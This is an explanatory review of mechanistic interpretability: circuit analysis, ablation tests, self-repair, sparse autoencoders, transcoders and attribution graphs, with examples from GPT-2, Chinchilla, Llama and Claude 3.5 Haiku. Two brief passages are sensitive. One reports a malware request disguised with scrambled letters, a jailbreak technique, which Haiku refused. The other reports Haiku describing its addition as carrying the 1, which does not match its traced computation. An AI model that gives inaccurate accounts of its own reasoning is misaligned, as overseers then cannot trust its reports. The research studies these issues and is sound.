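# How interpretability research changed course when complete circuits proved elusive

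## What a complete circuit was meant to be, and what researchers found instead

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but the computation itself comes from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. Anyone with access can inspect the weights, but they come with no description of what they do. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) describe the field in *Causal Abstraction* as the search for intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify a network's opaque details.

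*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the working method into three steps, which are decomposing the network into components, hypothesising what each component does, and testing the hypothesis. For a given behaviour, researchers hoped to find a complete circuit, meaning a subset of the network's parts and connections that accounts for all of the behaviour, so that nothing outside it matters. Small models gave some grounds for hope. Researchers examined one small network that had already been trained to add numbers the way a clock face does, and worked out that its method relied on a recognisable piece of mathematics, the Fourier transform.

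That success did not carry over to large language models, which had many overlapping parts and which researchers could explain only partly. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups changed what they worked on. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely.

### The parts of a language model

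A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector computed at a given layer and token. Each layer changes the vector only by adding to it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

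Two kinds of part do the adding. An attention head carries information between tokens: for the token at hand, it assigns a weight to every token so far and copies in information mainly from the ones with high weights. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one token at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron compares the incoming activation with a learned pattern and produces a number $a_n$, which is large when the pattern is present. It then adds a fixed vector $\mathbf{v}_n$, scaled by that number:

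$$\text{MLP output} = \sum_n a_n \mathbf{v}_n$$

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce it. Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can hold one scaling factor fixed and split any logit into the contributions of individual heads and neurons. Much circuit research consists of tracking these contributions.

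Finding out what the parts represent is harder. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and researchers usually treat it as a direction in activation space. As Sharkey and colleagues recount, neurons and attention heads each respond to several unrelated kinds of input, so dividing a network into its architectural components does not neatly separate its features.

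The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles. It can hold three if they sit 120 degrees apart, but each feature then produces a weak negative signal along the other two directions. This works as long as the three features rarely occur together. Under the same conditions, a layer with thousands of dimensions can store far more features than it has dimensions, and a single neuron then helps represent many of them.

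Researchers built the sparse autoencoder (SAE) to pull the features apart again. It is a second, much simpler network that rewrites an activation $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The encoder computes how strongly each dictionary entry, or latent, is present:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\mathbf{f}$ has many more entries than $\mathbf{x}$. The decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

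$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Training makes the following loss as small as possible, with the decoder's directions held to a fixed length:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises heavy use of latents, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Later variants impose sparsity differently, for instance by keeping only the few largest latents. Researchers hope that each latent will match one feature, but the loss doesn't require this, since it rewards only accuracy and sparsity.

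Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct is the error term $\mathbf{e}$:

$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{e}$$

This identity holds by definition, however good the SAE is. But $\mathbf{e}$ matters if the model goes on to use anything in it, so attribution graphs, a later method, keep $\mathbf{e}$ in the diagram.

### The indirect-object circuit and the tests it had to pass

The best early attempt at a complete circuit predates SAEs for language models and used attention heads as its units. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes sentences containing two names. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit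 of the other name, and averaged it over sentences from 15 templates. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 and ranks the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together carry out a simple procedure: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Others, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" into the output. To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues computed what each of the three would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

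The researchers checked the whole circuit using ablation, which means replacing a part's output with a neutral value to see what changes. Setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts rely on an earlier part's average output. So they replaced each part's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name occurs twice while preserving the grammar.

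A circuit is faithful if it performs like the whole model. This means $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, where $M$ is the model, $C$ is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and $F$ is the average logit difference. Here the gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's score.

Faithfulness is a weak test. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms in parallel, either of which suffices. A circuit that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful and misses half the story. Completeness therefore asks that the circuit and the model stay alike under damage: for every subset $K$ of the circuit's parts,

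$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ should be small.}$$

A circuit this size has too many subsets to check them all. When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets, or whole classes of heads, the gap stayed small. When they searched greedily for the most damaging subset, they found gaps as large as 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. These subsets mixed heads from different classes and mostly made no sense to a human reader. The team also tried a smaller circuit that left out the heads that push against the right name and those that serve only as backups. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so a researcher who relied on faithfulness alone would have preferred it, even though it was a worse explanation and failed even the easier completeness checks.

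Minimality asks whether every part earns its place. For each part $v$ there should be some subset $K$ of the others such that

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large.}$$

All 26 heads contributed something, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference. Other published circuits contain more unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which turned such criteria into formal statistical tests in 2024, reports two circuits that could lose 20% of their connections with little effect.

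The larger gap in the indirect-object circuit is that it doesn't explain the MLPs. The model still did the task well after researchers ablated any single MLP beyond the first, but it could not do the task at all when they ablated all of those later MLPs at once. The later MLPs therefore matter collectively, but nobody had worked out what they do. The researchers also could not explain the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads.

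The researchers did use the circuit to make a prediction. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" in an extra sentence should lead it to the wrong name. With the extra sentence, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time. They conceded that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing about the circuit.

Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because new findings can be compared with the existing circuit. In that paper, GPT-2 small got 79.7% of the prompts right, well below the 99.3% cited above, probably because that figure is based only on which of two names scores higher.

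### Causal scrubbing

Comparing a circuit's output with the model's tests whether researchers have identified the right parts, but not whether they are right about what each part computes. Redwood Research, the AI safety group behind the indirect-object work, proposed a stricter procedure at about the same time. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues present it as a way to score hypotheses about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it.

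Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats a hypothesis as a list of permitted substitutions. Suppose a small model classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, and someone claims that one head's output matters only through whether the string has as many opening as closing parentheses. Then it should be harmless to replace the head's activation with its activation on a different string that matches the original in this respect. Parts of the model that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can take their activations from any string. The tester makes all the permitted substitutions at once and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. If the hypothesis is right, the predictions should not get worse.

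The usual score is the percentage of loss recovered, where loss is the standard measure of how wrong a model's predictions are:

$$100 \times \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the model's outputs come from unrelated inputs. A score of 100% means the substitutions did no harm, and 0% means the hypothesis preserved nothing useful.

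Redwood's own hypotheses about small models and simple behaviours held up only partly. One concerned induction, a model's ability to continue a repeated sequence by predicting B after A if it has already seen A followed by B. According to the notes in *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, the initial hypothesis recovered 35% of the loss, and a refined version recovered 86%. For the parentheses model, the broad claims recovered between 88% and 93%, and a more detailed version recovered 72%.

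Even the 72% score overstates how good the explanation is. The scrubbed model had a loss of 1.22, worse than the 0.573 that a model would get by ignoring its input and always giving the same odds. The percentage came out high because the real model is extremely confident, which makes $L_{\text{random}}$ very large. Redwood's researchers still thought the result was meaningful, since a scrubbed model tends to stay confident even where it is now wrong. But in a later comment under the original post, someone who appears to have co-written it regrets having thought the team could interpret these scores. Much the same doubt applies to any single number for how much an explanation explains.

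### Scale, self-repair and bags of rules

GPT-2 small has 117 million weights, and an obvious worry was that circuit analysis would fail on larger models. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried it on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, about 600 times as many. They studied only how the model outputs the matching letter in a multiple-choice question once it has worked out which answer is right. A 7-billion-weight version of Chinchilla cannot do this and scores 26%, where guessing yields 25%. The 70-billion version scores 68%.

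The tools did scale. Out of 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, 45 components supplied 80% of the positive contributions to the correct letter's logit, followed by what the paper calls a "long tail" of small contributors. Transplanting the activations of those 45 components from one question to another recovered most of the model's accuracy on the transplanted question.

The team had less success explaining what the parts compute. The most interesting heads attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy it. They seemed to use a feature such as "nth item in a list", and the team could compress the relevant signals into three dimensions without losing performance. But when random letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A, B, C and D as labels, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. A feature based only on list position would work equally well with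 any letters, so the heads use a mix of something general and something specific to the usual four. The team described the heads' operation in a few lines of pseudocode and warned that the names in it are correct only to a first approximation. The pseudocode covers only the last stage of the task and leaves out how the model works out which answer is right.

Self-repair is a different problem because it affects the measurements themselves. Wang and colleagues had already run into it when they ablated all the name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the job. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-weight model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot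 be the general explanation.

Their argument relies on two measures of a part's importance. A part's direct effect is what it adds to a logit with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is the change in the logit when someone ablates the part and lets the rest of the network respond. On 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a player is known for, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because an ablation should also disrupt later parts of the network. When one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally push down the leading answer's logit, pushed it down less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

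This complicates every test described so far, because they all substitute activations and measure what changes. A part can matter a great deal in the intact model even if ablating it has little effect. It is also unclear which parts should count as the circuit. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the layer that normally performs the function or the layers that compensate when it is removed. They ablated whole layers, so they could not identify the heads or directions involved, and they offered only conjectures about why training produces the effect. The repair was incomplete, so ablation still provides some evidence of a part's importance. Work on the subject continues, and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) states a strong version of the claim in its title.

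Even when researchers can find a circuit, it may not contain an algorithm. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Meta's Llama3-8B completes prompts such as "226 – 68 =". A few attention heads bring the numbers to the final position, and MLPs in the upper half of the network write the answer. The circuit is highly faithful, reproducing 96% of the model's performance. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, are enough.

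The researchers then looked at what those neurons do. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when an operand falls within some interval. The model produces the right answer because enough of these neurons each raise its logit a little. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and nothing in it resembles carrying a digit.

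They used an automatic criterion to sort 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into such types, and the remaining 9% showed no clear pattern. Ablating all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the prompts where that rule applies by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. The drop was only partial because other rules cover the same prompts. Prompts the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons promoted the right answer slightly less strongly. The researchers had expected wrong answers to come from prompts with too few applicable rules.

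Humans drew up the list of rule types, as the authors say, so there could be a tidier description in terms nobody thought of. Llama3-8B also reads a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes digit-by-digit methods hard to learn, and a model that reads each digit separately might use a cleaner method. As it stands, the circuit nearly passes the faithfulness test, but its full explanation is a list of rules.

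These obstacles remain. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it may widen as models grow. Google DeepMind calls near-complete reverse-engineering "far out of reach" and lists superposition, self-repair and the persistent error of SAEs among the reasons. The team does not rule out that more time and investment would help. It acknowledges some progress on models built to be interpretable, a class that includes weight-sparse models, but sees no sign that this approach will become cheap enough to use for the most capable systems.

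### A core and a long tail

An explanation can be good and still far from complete. Suppose a model's logit difference on some task is 5.0. One attention head contributes 2.0 of it, and sixty neurons contribute 0.05 each, for a total of 3.0. The head alone explains 40%. Explaining half takes the head and ten neurons, or eleven parts, while explaining 90% takes the head and fifty neurons, or fifty-one parts. After the head, each additional percentage point requires interpreting one more neuron, and later neurons are no easier to interpret than earlier ones.

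Self-repair would make even the head's importance hard to measure. If later layers restored 70% of what the head supplies, ablating it would lower the score by 0.6 instead of 2.0, and the most important part of the network would seem to matter only as much as a dozen neurons.

Google DeepMind's team hypothesises that a behaviour in a real model has a legible core, which researchers can find and describe, plus a long tail of messy heuristics that each contribute a little. This fits the Chinchilla result closely and the indirect-object circuit fairly well. It fits arithmetic less well, since there the heuristics are most of the mechanism and the core is a few heads that move numbers around. If the hypothesis is right, a partial explanation can be true and useful, which matches Google DeepMind's remark that the field's successes came from "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". The last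 stretch to completeness would also take the most work and be the least informative. However, the size of the tail may depend on the units researchers choose, which *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) notes are often left undefined. Sixty neurons that look like messy heuristics when examined one at a time might be three or four features in a better dictionary.

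## Partial explanations that carry an error term

When researchers can describe the core of a behaviour but not its long tail, they can still list the tail as an unknown. Several groups began doing this in 2024. They added the unexplained remainder to the circuit as its own node, so that readers can see where it enters the computation and how much depends on it.

### SAE errors as parts of a circuit

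In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE latents instead of heads and neurons. They studied Pythia-70M and trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. An SAE's reconstruction plus its error exactly equals the original activation, so the researchers could redraw the model as a larger graph of latents and error vectors without changing its computation. At each token, each SAE contributes 64 possible latent nodes for every dimension of the activation, and a single error node.

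To find out which nodes matter, the researchers used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Their metric $m$ was the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's indirect effect is the change in $m$ when its activation $\mathbf{a}$ on the first prompt gives way to its activation on the second. Running the model once per node would take too long, so they estimated the effect from the gradient, which measures how fast $m$ changes as the activation changes:

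$$\text{IE} \approx \nabla_{\mathbf{a}} m \cdot (\mathbf{a}_{\text{second}} - \mathbf{a}_{\text{first}})$$

This formula underestimated the effects of some early nodes, so the researchers took the gradient at ten points between the two activations. Nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold went into the circuit, and the threshold was the same for error nodes and latents.

On four subject-verb agreement tasks, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The comparison favours the latents, as the paper acknowledges, because each error node is a whole vector but counts as one node. So the team also tried removing the error nodes. Without the MLP and attention errors, the circuits did somewhat worse, and without the residual-stream errors, they broke down badly. SAE errors made up only 1% to 15% of the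 variance in the activations, so errors that are small by that measure can still be essential to the behaviour.

The circuits that people read were smaller still. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like do/does", the team raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, few enough to label by hand. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the clause about the managers begins and ends, and the late ones promote a singular or plural verb. The account is easy to follow, but the circuit's faithfulness is 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the model with everything ablated and 1 is the intact model.

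A partial explanation like this can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On balanced data, it got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. A human reviewer then inspected the latents in the classifier's circuit and ablated those that seemed to be about gender. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected if the two were unrelated.

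### From autoencoders to transcoders

SAE latents are awkward parts for a circuit because an SAE describes an activation and not a computation. Suppose one latent is active before an MLP and another after it. The first affects the second through thousands of neurons, each of which responds nonlinearly to its whole input, so the size of the effect depends on everything else in the activation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) offers a way round this. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to imitate the MLP. It reads the MLP's input $\mathbf{x}$ and tries to produce the MLP's output $\mathbf{y}$:

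$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each transcoder latent computes one weighted sum of the input, applies a threshold, and writes a fixed vector to the output. Researchers can calculate directly from these vectors how strongly one latent drives another. A later variant adds a direct linear path from input to output, and *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that this variant offers a better trade-off than SAEs between making latents interpretable and preserving the model's predictions.

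At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, let each latent write to several layers. In their cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, \mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ contains the activations of the latents that read from layer $\ell'$. The design shortens circuits in which a model strengthens the same signal layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from a separate transcoder for each layer contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The CLT merges them into latents in layer 1.

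Substituting the CLT for all the MLPs yields a replacement model. The best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. To exclude trivial predictions, the team used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors compound across layers because mistakes in early layers produce unfamiliar inputs for later ones.

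### Building an attribution graph

A replacement whose output differs from the original's half the time can't explain much, so Ameisen and colleagues built a separate, corrected version for each prompt. They ran the original model on the prompt, recorded the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's approximation of it at every layer and token, and added these differences to the replacement as constants. Because the constants make up for all of the CLT's errors, the corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original. The constants are the error nodes in the graph.

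Next, they froze the attention patterns (the weights each head assigns to the tokens so far) at their values on this prompt. They also froze the factors by which the model rescales its activations. With these fixed, an attention head only copies and linearly transforms information, and the only nonlinear step left is each latent's threshold.

This makes influence easy to define. The total input $h_t$ to a latent $t$, before the threshold, is a plain sum over all the nodes $s$ that feed into it:

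$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}, \qquad A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount that one unit of this activation adds to the target. For two latents at the same token with no attention in between, $w_{s \to t}$ is the dot product of what $s$ writes and what $t$ reads. Otherwise, it also includes the paths through the frozen attention heads. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same kind of graph, describes how a single backward pass yields all the edges into one target.

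The prompt's token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and the error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. A researcher who traces an answer backwards therefore stops at either a token in the prompt or an error node, and the graph doesn't show what caused an error node.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The team ranked nodes by their total influence on the answer, direct and indirect, and discarded the weakest. This typically removed nine tenths of the nodes and reduced the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then labelled the remaining latents, mostly by looking at texts that activate them, and grouped similar ones by hand.

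The graph so far describes only the replacement model, so the researchers' last step was to test it on the original model. They pushed a group of latents to the opposite of their normal activations and checked whether later latents and the answer changed as expected from the graph. Over many pairs of latents, the influence computed from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention but much worse many layers later.

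### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Addition is an especially clear case because a researcher can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and plot exactly when a latent is active, instead of guessing from samples of text.

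On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph contains several parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer. Latents for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed a latent for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds one for "the sum is near 92". Another route computes the last digit. Latents for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a latent for that specific pair, which feeds "the sum ends in 5". The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

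The latents for specific pairs work like entries in a memorised addition table, and there is a mathematical reason for the model to need them. A latent's total input is one contribution from the first number plus another from the second, $h(a,b) = p(a) + q(b)$, and therefore

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

A latent that detected "the sum is 5" directly would need a positive input for both 1+4 and 2+3. Each number contributes separately to the input, so the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4 have the same total as those for 1+4 and 2+3. That total would be positive, so the latent would wrongly switch on for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4. Detecting particular pairs first and then combining them avoids the problem.

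The results of interventions mostly matched the graph. Suppressing the "ends in 6" latents weakened the whole last-digit route but left the size estimate almost intact, and the model answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9+9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, though the same logic predicts 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns. When asked how it had got 95, Haiku described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools, which doesn't correspond to anything in the graph.

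The pair latent for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic. In one text, it helps predict the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which requires adding the volume number to the journal's founding year. Replacing this latent with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence of a general mechanism than any single sum would be.

These are the same kinds of overlapping rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in the neurons of Llama3-8B. The graph also shows how the rules feed into one another, but it is incomplete. Among other things, the researchers left out the latents that recognise the prompt as a maths problem because they considered them uninteresting. Some of their labels were also wrong. They at first took the latent for 6 and 9 to mean "the sum ends in 5" because they had looked only at text samples.

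Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that the published examples are a biased sample. The estimate is the team's impression of prompts it chose itself, so another group might get a different figure. Researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire AI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere joined Anthropic in replicating and extending the method, and published the results on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools.

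### Two scores for how much a graph explains

Ameisen and colleagues proposed two scores for the share of a graph that runs through latents and not through error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, define both of them formally. The first step is to convert each node's incoming edges into shares of the total, ignoring signs:

$$\hat{A}_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{u} |A_{u \to t}|}$$

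If a latent receives 3.0 and −1.0 from two other latents and 1.0 from an error node, 80% of its input by absolute value comes from latents.

The completeness score averages this percentage over all nodes, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the answer. This score is unrelated to the completeness test for the indirect-object circuit. The replacement score follows whole paths. It is the probability that a random walk backwards from the answer, with each step chosen in proportion to the shares, ends at a token of the prompt rather than at an error node. The walk must end at one or the other because only these have no inputs.

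The two scores can differ widely because losses multiply along a path. If every node draws 80% of its input from latents, the share of influence along three-step paths that avoids error nodes is

$$0.8^3 = 0.512$$

or about 51%. Over five steps it is 33%. A graph in which each step looks well explained can therefore leave most of the route from prompt to answer interrupted.

In one of Anthropic's examples, the CLT graph and the per-layer transcoder graph for the same prompt had similar completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. The likely reason is that paths are longer with per-layer transcoders. On another prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT. $0.80^{2.3}$ is about 0.60 and $0.78^{3.7}$ is about 0.40, close to the two replacement scores, though the match is partly luck because the prompts differ.

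Pruning lowers the scores because discarded nodes count as errors. For a prompt about an acronym, the graph's completeness was 0.58 with 27 nodes, 0.70 with 55, 0.83 with 137, and 0.87 with 236. The long tail appears here too, since the first 28 extra nodes raised the score by 12 points and the last 99 raised it by 4.

A graph can score high without anyone understanding it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph built from all the model's neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, because the neurons reproduce the MLP with no error. That graph is complete, but people can't read most of it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a stricter version of the scores, which counts only the latents that someone has sorted into groups and treats all others as unexplained.

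### How large the remainder is, and what it contains

*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, reported an early measurement of SAE error in a large model. The researchers trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they substituted its reconstructions for the real activations at a single layer, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. Tracing a circuit would require such substitutions at many layers.

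Later dictionaries also leave a good deal out. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training CLTs, reports that its CLTs for two small models explain about 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. The table lists this figure with others, though the measures differ slightly and SAEs have an easier task than transcoders because they only reproduce their own input.

| Model | Dictionary | Variance left unexplained | Source |
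|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | SAEs | 1–15% | Marks and colleagues |
| 18-layer research model | CLT, 10 million latents | about 11.5% | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | CLT, 30 million latents | 21.7% | Ameisen and colleagues |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | CLTs | about 20–30% | *CLT-Forge* |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT, 1.2 million latents | 27.1% | Zhuo and colleagues |

Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of latents cut the unexplained variance by about 11%. At that rate, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many latents, assuming the trend continues far beyond the fourfold range they tested.

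Part of the remainder consists of concepts that the dictionary hasn't learned yet. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) added latents from a large SAE to a smaller one trained on the same activations. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, which means they captured information that the smaller SAE had left in its error. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reports that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.

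Missing concepts don't seem to explain all of the error. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) studied the unexplained part, borrowing the term "dark matter" for it. A linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. A linear function can pick up a missing concept that lies along a direction in the activation. The other half of the error contained fewer unlearned concepts, and SAEs trained on it did worse. Larger SAEs also tended to do poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* raises the possibility that some of the error is irreducible, though nobody has shown this.

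Growing the dictionary also has a drawback, because the latents become narrower. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. The latents became more specialised as the CLT grew. So a bigger dictionary shrinks the error term but leaves people with more latents to read and group.

The unexplained remainder is also unevenly distributed. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and letters, and Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph contained latents related to refusal, but the team couldn't trace what had activated them. A CLT probably does worst on prompts like this one, which are unlike ordinary text.

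### The part that attention decides

Error nodes show where something is missing, but the graph doesn't mark the gap left by frozen attention patterns. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't explain why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a latent that is active on the correct option, but not to whatever made the model pick 1945. The Chinchilla analysis stopped at the same point.

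This does not lower either score, because attention patterns enter the graph as constants rather than errors. A graph can therefore score well even when it omits the step that determined the answer.

Attention is harder to trace because it depends on two tokens at once. A head computes how much token $i$ attends to token $j$ from the product

$$s_{ij} = \mathbf{x}_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, \mathbf{x}_j$$

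where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are weight matrices. If each activation is a sum of latents and an error, the product becomes a sum over pairs, one member from each token. With 200 latents active on each side, that makes 40,000 pairs for one head and one pair of tokens, and the error term appears on both sides. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues published a method of this kind in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* and used it to revisit cases such as induction. It lets a graph include some reasons for attending to a token, at the price of making the graph more complicated.

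Another approach is to change the model itself. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers in 2026 fine-tuned a language model so that each attention head attended to only a few tokens, and its performance stayed close to the original's. Attribution graphs of the altered model had fewer intermediate components and were easier to analyse. However, these graphs explain the altered model, and they may miss computation that the original did with its extra attention.

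### Better replacements, and replacements that cheat

Much of the work on replacement models since 2025 has tried to shrink the error without adding latents. Zhuo and colleagues found that some layers are much harder to imitate than others. When they gave every layer of Qwen3-8B-Base ten active latents per token, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) left under 4% of the variance unexplained in the last layer but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. They then had all 36 layers share a budget of 360 active latents per token. Middle layers received up to 14 latents, and the last layer received fewer than one on average.

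The gain was modest. Unexplained variance fell from 27.6% to 27.1%, completeness rose from 0.894 to 0.902, and replacement rose from 0.577 to 0.617. On 100 prompts of ordinary text, more than a third of the influence on the answer still came from error nodes, even with the best of these CLTs.

Other researchers have questioned whether latents are the right units. Barez and colleagues describe an Anthropic proposal called MOLT, which replaces an MLP with a few linear transformations selected from a learned set. Its units are operations, such as rotating a vector, rather than properties of the input, so they may suit arithmetic better.

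A replacement with a smaller error doesn't necessarily compute its output in the same way as the original. An example in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses a tiny network that calculates absolute values. Two neurons do this exactly for one number, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. If one input appears very often in the training data, a transcoder can learn a latent that memorises its answer. This gives the right output and keeps the number of active latents low, but the original network contains no such shortcut.

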